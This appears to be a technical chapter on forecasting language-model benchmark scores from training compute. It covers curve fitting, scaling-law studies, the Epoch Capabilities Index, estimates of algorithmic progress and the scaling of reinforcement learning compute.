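Most people who pay for compute want a model that gets more answers right, and they care about lower loss only if it leads to that. Benchmarks measure correct answers more directly than loss does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Researchers call these tests downstream tasks because they come after pretraining.

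According to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), forecasters traditionally predict a downstream score in two steps. They fit a power law with a floor to predict loss from compute, then fit a second curve to predict the score from loss. The second curve is harder to determine because accuracy can rise very unevenly even when loss falls steadily.

### From loss to accuracy

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model to explain the unevenness. Let L be the reducible loss per token, so that the model gives the correct token a probability of about e^(−L). If an answer needs T correct tokens and the errors are independent, then

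accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT).

Because L is a power law in compute, accuracy plotted against log compute follows an S-shaped curve called the Gompertz curve. If LT starts at 5 and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, the rate in the corrected Chinchilla fit, accuracy rises over seven such increases from 0.7% to 4%, 11%, 23%, 38%, 53%, 65% and 75%. The same proportional cut in loss adds 3 points at the start, about 15 in the middle and 10 at the end.

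The formula also explains why some tasks improve at larger scales than others. An answer with twice as many tokens needs half the loss to reach the same accuracy, which takes 49 times the compute under the corrected fit. When accuracy is close to 100%, the error rate is roughly LT, so halving the error rate also requires halving the loss. The assumption of independent errors is an idealisation, since a real model can sometimes correct its mistakes.

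On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. A larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 3% but raise that of one wrong answer from 1% to 4%. Its loss on the correct answer would improve, but it would now pick the wrong one.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how the choice of score affects the correlation between benchmark results and training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They calculated this correlation separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they calculated that probability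 relative to only the listed options, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability, did little to restore them.

### Floors and ceilings

A model that guesses at random on a four-option test scores about 25%, so weak models of very different quality can get nearly the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little or no better than chance, and some scored below it because they couldn't handle the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rose by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. An analyst with data from only the smaller models would have estimated almost no gain from added compute.

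On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI found a steeper slope of around 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, but with much more scatter. Even on GPQA Diamond, individual models can be far from the trend. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about 10²⁴ FLOP, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 21 times as much compute. The compute figures are also uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to a difference of about 9 points at 12 points per tenfold increase.

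Scores near zero cause the same trouble on tests without answer options. In one example, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fits a sigmoid in model size to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on a mathematics competition. The curve predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. Two scores near zero barely constrain the sigmoid's midpoint and steepness, so the fit can put the rise nearly anywhere.

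Their remedy is to make the test easier by a controlled amount. They reveal part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token, until even small models score above zero. Then they fit one surface to compute C and hint level H together:

score = max(F, B + (U − B)·σ(β₁log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

F is the score of a model that has not begun to improve, U is the ceiling, and B is the lower end of the sigmoid. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe at twelve compute budgets. From models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score of a 10²³ FLOP model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models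 up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. The method requires a worked solution to every problem, and the Delphi forecast also required a suitable stronger model.

Benchmark scores can also level off below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a curve that levels off at 100% will overestimate the gains still to come. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that reliable estimates of benchmark ceilings are rarely available.

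### Three curves through two points

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50%. An analyst could describe the pair in at least three ways:

- **Straight line in log compute.** Each tenfold adds 10 points.
- **Logistic curve from 0% to 100%.** Each tenfold multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, from 40:60 to 50:50 and then to 60:40.
- **Power law in error.** Each tenfold multiplies the error rate by 5/6, from 60% to 50% and then to 41.7%. The exponent is −0.079.

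| Curve | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20.0% | 40% | 50% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Logistic | 22.9% | 40% | 50% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Power law in error | 13.6% | 40% | 50% | 58.3% | 65.3% | 75.9% |

Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so all three fit the two data points exactly, and the fit gives no reason to prefer one. The choice hardly matters for the next tenfold increase in compute, because the predicted scores are within 2 points of one another. But at 10²⁹ FLOP they are 14 points apart, and the power law implies 2.4 times as many errors as the straight line. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, models would get from 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ FLOP in under six years.

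Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would probably not show which curve is right. The straight line and the logistic curve both predict a score of 60% there, and the power law predicts a score 1.7 points lower. On a 200-question test, a score near 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Even if the first two scores were exact, the test would need about 3,300 questions for the 1.7-point difference to reach 1.96 standard errors.

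Small models take less compute to train and can be more informative. At 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute of the 10²⁶ model, the logistic curve and the power law differ by 9 points, more than three standard errors on the same 200 questions. Distinguishing the straight line from the logistic curve requires scores nearer the ends of the scale, where the logistic curve flattens. All of this assumes that the small models follow the same training recipe as the larger ones and that the test has no guessing floor. On a four-option test, small models would score near 25% by guessing, whichever curve described the larger models.

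The floor also changes the forecast. If the logistic curve starts from 25% instead of zero, the same two points lead to 62.5% at 10²⁶ FLOP and 91.7% at 10²⁹, which is above the straight line. Lowering the ceiling to 90% as well reduces the 10²⁹ forecast to 84.9%. Even an analyst who is sure the curve is logistic can be off by 8 points by guessing the floor wrong.

### How often a clean trend holds

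Real benchmarks often fail to follow any of these curves neatly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined data from two earlier projects, one led by Gadre and the other by Magnusson. Gadre's team had trained models of various sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues checked whether each task's score formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

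score = a·e^(cx) + b,

where x is the loss on a chosen validation text.

Lourie and colleagues found that scores improved along a straight line as loss fell on only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. One project chose the 46 tasks, so they are not a random sample of all benchmarks. If they were, the 95% interval for the share would be 26% to 54%. The 39% also excludes tasks that follow a sigmoid, which Lourie and colleagues classed as irregular because they considered sigmoids difficult to extrapolate. Scores were plotted against loss, so the 39% does not directly measure how often they rise predictably with compute.

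They also found that the trend depends on choices that look minor, such as the text used to measure the loss. When the loss was measured on ordinary web text, models trained on two different collections, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same line for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When it was measured on computer code, C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which collection came out ahead.

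The test set-up also mattered. Gadre's and Magnusson's projects shared ten tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly in Magnusson's results but changed direction in Gadre's, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no apparent trend in Magnusson's results. Lourie and colleagues conclude that the models' narrow range of losses hid the trend, since it appeared in Gadre's results, which covered a wider range.

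### When forecasts succeed

The best evidence for predictable scores comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from compute. They kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed at 20 and fitted

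−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy and A and α differ between benchmarks. This is the Gompertz curve again, reached by looking at data instead of by deriving it from the loss. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the scores so that chance counted as zero. Applied to the example of 40% and 50%, without a guessing floor, their formula gives 59% at 10²⁶ FLOP and 80% at 10²⁹.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. They argue that the two-step method, which forecasts the loss and then uses it to forecast the score, does worse because errors in the first forecast carry over into the second.

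A small error over a 6.7-fold increase in compute is weak evidence for the curve itself, because the three curves in the table are within 2 points of one another even after a tenfold increase. In the team's own comparison, for example, a rival curve with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points and beat the simpler formula on six of the twelve benchmarks. Both are accurate enough for planning the next model, but neither has been shown to hold over a 10,000-fold increase.

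*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy at earlier checkpoints. The average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. However, this method doesn't give forecasters an exponent or slope to report.

Krajewski and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues disagree largely because they held different things fixed. Krajewski's team, at Apple, used one recipe at a time, allowed an S-shaped curve, and excluded from its extrapolation fits any run that scored within 5 points of chance. Lourie and colleagues compared different training texts, validation texts and test formats, and required a straight line. Their result is a fair warning to anyone who borrows a trend from another laboratory, but it is less relevant to a developer who trains a series of models with one recipe and tests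 them all in the same way.

Keeping the pretraining data fixed seems especially important. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that models with identical loss can differ substantially on downstream tasks. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded to capability as long as the pretraining data stayed the same, even when the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changed.

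Averaging across benchmarks or repeated training runs also makes scores easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre's team, whose results on 46 separate tasks look irregular, reported clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a single random seed at each compute budget, the average error of their Delphi forecasts was 10.2 points, compared with 3.3 when they averaged over all the seeds they had.

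### Fitting curves across published models

Few people outside the large laboratories can train a series of models with one recipe. What they have is hundreds of published models with different data and methods, the very conditions under which trends tend to break down. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to use them. They assume that all models share a few underlying abilities, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities:

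- ability = θ·log C + ν, where each family has its own θ and ν
- score = σ(β·ability + α), where all families share β and α

They estimated the abilities from 77 models in 21 families by combining scores on eight standard benchmarks (the next section covers how to merge benchmarks into one scale). Within each family they examined, the main ability rose almost linearly with log compute, but the slopes differed widely, from 0.52 per tenfold increase in compute for Llama 2 to 0.13 for OPT, an older family. The same tenfold increase therefore raised the main ability four times as much in Llama 2 as in OPT, a difference that a single line fitted to all the models would not have shown.

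To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. On a Persian question-answering task, the predictions were typically off by about 6 points, compared with 14 for a sigmoid function of training compute. On two-digit multiplication, they were off by 10 points, compared with 35. Ruan and colleagues also published forecasts in advance and reported that they held up for 20 later models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

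These successes show that some test scores predict others. To estimate the effect of compute from such a forecast, an analyst also needs θ and ν for the model family. For a new family, nobody knows these values until several of its models exist.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what a given pretraining budget can achieve after good post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable one. They used thousands of published models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark they estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed, and described it with a sigmoid:

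boundary = y₀ + R·σ(a + b·log₁₀C), with b ≥ 0.

Here y₀ is the lower limit and R is the height of the rise. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up towards the top of the plotted scores. Zhang and colleagues chose a quantile over the highest score because a single odd model can set the highest score. A variant of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best variant scored 36%. The highest score also tends to rise simply because people publish more models.

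At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundaries are 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. These figures describe the best results that developers typically get, so they are not comparable with Epoch AI's 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, which describes the trend across models in general.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries held for later models. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and tested them on the next. If a boundary still holds, 98% of the newer models should score at or below it. On average, the actual share differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid, 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Using compute in the sigmoid therefore reduced the error by about two-fifths. These are errors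 in the share of models at or below the curve, so a 2.2-point error does not mean that the curve predicts accuracy to within 2.2 points.

The check also covers only amounts of compute found in both periods. It therefore does not test extrapolation to larger budgets, though it does show that a boundary can last from one period to the next.

The boundaries were stable for four of the six benchmarks, namely BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test) and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning). For each of these, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within 2 points of the target. The mathematics boundary kept moving, and the IFEval boundary did too, but less. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still held as upper limits, with the main exceptions again on MATH Level 5.

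In a separate fit by model size and release date, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Later models of a given size may have trained on more text, and so used more compute, which could explain part of both increases. But on MATH Level 5, newer models scored above the old boundary even at the same pretraining compute, mostly at the high end of the range. Because newer models also tend to use more compute, fitting one curve to all periods would overstate the effect of compute by including gains that came from better training methods.

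## A combined capability index and the role of algorithms

Most benchmarks reach their ceiling within a few years, so no single one can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale that covers both weak and strong models. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The combined scale lets researchers measure the effect of training compute over a much wider range. But training methods also improved over the years it covers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from compute.

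### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

The index rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the previous section.

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's steepness, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

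Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates steepness with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. Steepness is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. If an old model and a newer one took the same easy test, and the newer one took the same hard test as an even later model, the fit can place all three on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They used least squares to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together.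 The fit used no information about compute or release dates, so any relation between capability and compute comes from the scores.

The units are arbitrary because the predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every steepness is halved, or if the same constant is added to every capability and difficulty. The Rosetta Stone paper fixed the scale using an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, and on that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets these models at 130 and 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points.

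A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that tests how well models read images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the index into four abilities, including scientific knowledge and agentic work. If compute raises these abilities at different rates, the slope of the combined index is an average that depends on the mix of benchmarks.

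### The Bayesian revision

The error bars in the Rosetta Stone paper show how far a model's estimated capability could move before the fitting error grew by 5%. They are a sensitivity check with no stated coverage rate. Epoch AI later used the bootstrap. In its September 2026 data, the 90% interval runs from 148.6 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1 and from 85.6 to 103.4 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023.

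In November 2026, Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a new method. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which describes the values that are plausible before the data come in, and updates it with the data. Epoch AI gives capability and difficulty wide, flat priors, so the scores do most of the work. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is:

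standard deviation of a score = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. With σ_b = 0.1, scores should scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, but only 6 around an expected 90%. A noisy benchmark has less influence on a model's position than a consistent one.

The fit produces thousands of draws, each a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses. Epoch AI reports each model's average capability and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the capability if the statistical model and priors are right. To compare two models, an analyst can subtract one capability from the other in every draw and look at the spread of the differences. Fitting a line of capability against compute in every draw would give a spread of slopes that reflects the uncertainty in the index. The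 uncertainty from the scatter of models around each line would still have to be added.

The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because Epoch AI rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. None of the intervals accounts for the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

### Estimating the slope within model families

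To estimate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line:

C_m = k·ln F_m + b

F_m is the model's training compute in FLOP, k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the training method. A higher b means a model reaches the same capability with less compute. Models in one family share a training recipe, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Separate estimates of k within three families of Meta's Llama models were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. Multiplying this average by ln 10 gives a slope of 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute, or about 9 index points.

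Each of these slopes comes from only four models. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores make it possible to redo the calculation with confidence intervals, using the approximation from the Chinchilla section that compute is proportional to model size times training tokens:

| Model family | Models | Index points per tenfold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4 | 12.4 | 9.8 to 14.9 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 12.6 | −6.5 to 31.7 |
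| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 8.1 | −14.2 to 30.4 |
| All three, with a common slope | 11 | 10.2 | 6.8 to 13.7 |

The interval for Llama 2 is wide because its 34-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 13-billion-parameter one, and four models are too few to estimate the noise well. Its slope has a p-value of 0.10, so a reader looking only at significance would conclude that compute had no detectable effect on Llama 2. The fit in the last row gives each family its own b but assumes one slope for all three, which makes the slope estimate much more precise.

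Even that interval is probably too narrow. It is calculated as if the index scores were exact, although the 90% intervals for the oldest and smallest models are almost 20 points wide. It also covers only one company's models, none from the latest generation.

### More compute and better methods at the same time

A regression across all models has far more data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found with such a regression that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of ln F, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. This is 1.5 times as steep as the common slope within the Llama families and lies above that slope's 95% interval. Ho and colleagues warn that such a regression is likely to overestimate k.

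The reason is that newer models have both more compute and better methods. Suppose capability depends on compute and on the release date:

C = s·x + a·t

Here x is log₁₀ of compute, t is the date in years, s is the true capability gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and a is the yearly gain from better methods. If every new model uses more compute than the last and log₁₀ compute rises by a steady g each year, then t equals x/g plus a constant, so a regression on compute alone will give a slope of s + a/g. Ho and colleagues estimate a at about 0.30 units a year. With s = 0.39 and compute growing fivefold a year (g = 0.7), the regression would give about 0.8 units per tenfold increase, roughly twice the true effect.

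Cunningham and colleagues' slope is about 0.63 in the same units, which falls between the two. This is expected because developers release small and large models at the same time, so compute is only loosely related to release date.

Adding the release date to the regression isolates the effect of compute only to the extent that models released at the same time differ in compute and not in method, and they often differ in both. Many small models are distilled, meaning they are trained on the outputs of a larger model, whose compute isn't counted in their total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis and found that including them hardly changed the average k, which fell from 0.168 to 0.163. But they note that developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled.

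The share of recent progress that a forecaster would credit to compute depends on the slope. According to Epoch AI, the most capable models have gained 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. (Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.) At the common Llama slope, fivefold growth in training compute would account for about 7 of those points, or half, with a range of roughly one-third to two-thirds. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would account for three-quarters. Both calculations assume that a slope from ordinary pretraining applies to reasoning models, which also gain from reinforcement learning and inference compute.

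### Compute-equivalent gains

Researchers often express a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. If methods improve so that developers need only a sixth of the compute for the same capability, the gain is 6. For a whole year of progress, Ho and colleagues' equation implies that

yearly gain = e^(ΔC/k)/G,

where ΔC is the yearly rise in the capability of the best models and G is the yearly growth in their training compute. The top of the fraction is the growth in effective compute, which combines actual compute with better methods.

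Because the slope k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated yearly gain. With G = 5 and the paper's estimate of ΔC = 0.55, the Llama 2 value of k gives a yearly gain of about 3, the average gives 5, and the Llama 3.1 value gives 20. A smaller k means that compute contributes less to the rise in capability, so better methods must account for more of it. Ho and colleagues report a central estimate of about 6 and a range from 1 to 50. They are suspicious of the low Llama 3.1 slope, which produces the highest estimates, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

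Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method, which looks for models that reach the same capability with less compute. Its estimates of the yearly fall in required compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median near 10-fold. The researchers consider this method unreliable.

Measurement error alone could produce much of that spread. Since the index rises 10.2 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 5-point error in the difference between two models is equivalent to a threefold error in compute. If the models came out three months apart, converting the result to a yearly rate raises that error to the fourth power, to about 90-fold. Comparing models released several years apart would reduce the problem, but few such pairs have similar capabilities.

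Other estimates are lower or similar. Cunningham and colleagues list a threefold yearly gain for pretraining and two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This last figure tracks a single, low level of performance, so it may miss improvements that help only larger models.

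### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

All of this assumes that a better method raises b without changing k, so that its compute-equivalent gain is the same for every model. Some methods may instead make the line steeper. Suppose an old method has k = 0.15, a new one has k = 0.18, and they perform equally well at 10²¹ FLOP. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is then (F/10²¹)^0.2, which is 1 at 10²¹ FLOP, 2.5 at 10²³ and 6.3 at 10²⁵.

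Researchers call such methods scale-dependent, and they make it impossible to divide progress cleanly between compute and algorithms. For example, a developer might move from the old method at 10²¹ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total gain of 1.66 units. If the compute is added first, it contributes 1.38 units and the new method contributes the remaining 0.28. If the method is changed first, it contributes nothing, and the added compute accounts for the whole gain. Better data would not show which split is right, because 0.28 units of the gain require both changes.

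Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability is

C = min(A, T)·T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Starting from A = T, making the algorithms ten times better does nothing by itself, and ten times more compute multiplies capability by 10. Doing both multiplies it by 100. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop too, however good the algorithms became.

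There is evidence that real algorithms behave partly like this. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold for a small model and 98-fold for a large one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the issue but had too little data to test it, so they assume that gains are the same at every scale.

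How much this matters in practice depends on the scale at which a gain is measured. If a company compares two methods at the size of its latest training runs, the gain it measures is valid at that size, even if it would be different for a small model. This measurement helps show what a new method is worth today. It is less useful for forecasting what would happen if compute stopped growing, because some gains measured while compute was rising may have depended on that rise.

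### One slope and several elasticities

Economists usually state the effect of compute as an elasticity, which relates percentage changes in capability to percentage changes in compute. Percentage changes need a scale with a meaningful zero, which the index (ECI) lacks, so Cunningham and colleagues defined capability as e^ECI. The elasticity of capability with respect to compute, F, then equals the slope of the index on ln F, which is 6.5.

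Other definitions of capability give very different elasticities from the same slope. One alternative is the time horizon (covered in detail in a later section), which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon.

| Definition of capability | Elasticity | Effect of ten times more compute |
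|---|---|---|
| e^ECI | 6.5 | 3.2 million times higher |
| e^(ECI/10) | 0.65 | 4.5 times higher |
| Time horizon, doubling every 5 points | 0.90 | 8 times longer |
| The index itself, starting from 150 | 0.043 | 10% higher |

Each row describes the same 15-point rise. Cunningham and colleagues' definition would have given the e^(ECI/10) row if Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 13 and 15 instead of 130 and 150. So an elasticity of 6.5 does not show that capability responds strongly to compute, and it is comparable with another study's elasticity only if both use the same definition.

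Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that the number depends on this choice but their main calculation does not. They ask whether AI progress could speed itself up without any growth in outside inputs such as compute. The answer depends on the elasticity of capability multiplied by the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. Rescaling capability raises one and lowers the other by the same factor, so their product stays the same. With their values, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra index point raised research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5). They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%.

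The confounding described earlier affects this threshold. If the slope is 10.2 points per tenfold instead of 15, the elasticity falls to 4.4 and the threshold rises to 23%. Across the 95% interval for the common Llama slope, the threshold ranges from 17% to 34%. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the threshold has not been reached would still hold, by a wider margin.

### Whether capability has a unit

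A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index with IQ. Both can rank test-takers sensibly, but the distances between them depend on the choice of statistical model. With the logistic curve, rising from 50% to 88% on a benchmark is twice as large a gain as rising from 27% to 50%. With the Gompertz curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, it is 2.7 times as large.

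Epoch AI more confidently describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The essay concedes that the choice of curve has only a small effect on the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so most reasonable curves would show a similar trend.

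The larger concern it raises is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test the mathematics and coding that reasoning models are good at. Part of the apparent acceleration, from 6 index points a year for non-reasoning models to 14 for reasoning models, could therefore come from the change in benchmarks. If so, a regression across all models would attribute some of the benchmarks' effect to compute, because the newest models also use the most compute.

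Since capability has no natural unit, the best approach is to compare amounts of compute instead. If one method reaches a given capability level with 10²⁴ FLOP and another reaches it with 10²³, the second is ten times as efficient. Any rescaling of capability that preserves the order of the models leaves that ratio unchanged, because models with equal scores before the rescaling have equal scores after it. Ho and colleagues make the related point that estimates of algorithmic progress don't require an intuitive interpretation of the capability score.

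The reply holds fully only for direct comparisons at equal capability, the method that gave estimates from 2 to 400. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6 uses the slope k. Changing the scale's units would not affect this estimate, but stretching one part of the scale would bend the straight line and change the result. Even a direct comparison depends on the choice of benchmarks, since two models with the same index score may differ greatly in coding ability.

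Within those limits, compute ratios can also express the effect of added compute without a unit of capability. If better methods cut the compute required sixfold each year, using ten times more compute has the same effect as about 1.3 years of improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the yearly reduction is 4-fold using the Llama 2 slope and 20-fold using the Llama 3.1 slope. At those rates, the tenfold increase equals about 1.7 years and 0.8 years of improvement, respectively.

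## Reinforcement learning compute and its ceiling

The slopes in the previous section describe pretraining, but developers of reasoning models also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone doesn't teach a model to get answers right, because a plausible continuation of a maths problem can be a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce attempts that score well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that the score can come from a second model trained on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. All the experiments in this section use automatic checks.

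*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large systematic study of how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and most of its experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (on older chips) for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model, which was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues combined the training choices that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

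### The ScaleRL curve

The team held back 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and the team recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct. They then fitted a sigmoid to the pass rate R as a function of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R₀ is the starting pass rate.
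- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness of the rise.

This is the sigmoid from the first section in different notation, with k = B·ln 10.

Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. In their longest run, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 from both starting points.

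The power law does badly here because its gain per tenfold increase in compute is largest at the start and then falls, so it can't follow a run whose gains speed up before they slow down. Once C is far above C_mid, the sigmoid behaves like a power law with the same ceiling. A power law fitted only to the data from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours did give the right ceiling, but by then the run had used most of the compute that a forecast could have saved.

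### The slope at each point of the curve

Let q be the share of the total gain that the model has made so far, so that q = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B). Differentiating R with respect to log₁₀C gives the local slope per tenfold:

slope = (A − R₀)·B·ln(10)·q(1 − q)

The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where q is ½, q(1 − q) is ¼ and the slope is (A − R₀)·B·ln(10)/4. When the model has made 90% of its gain, q(1 − q) is 0.09 and the slope has fallen to 36% of its peak. At 99% of the gain, the slope is 4% of its peak.

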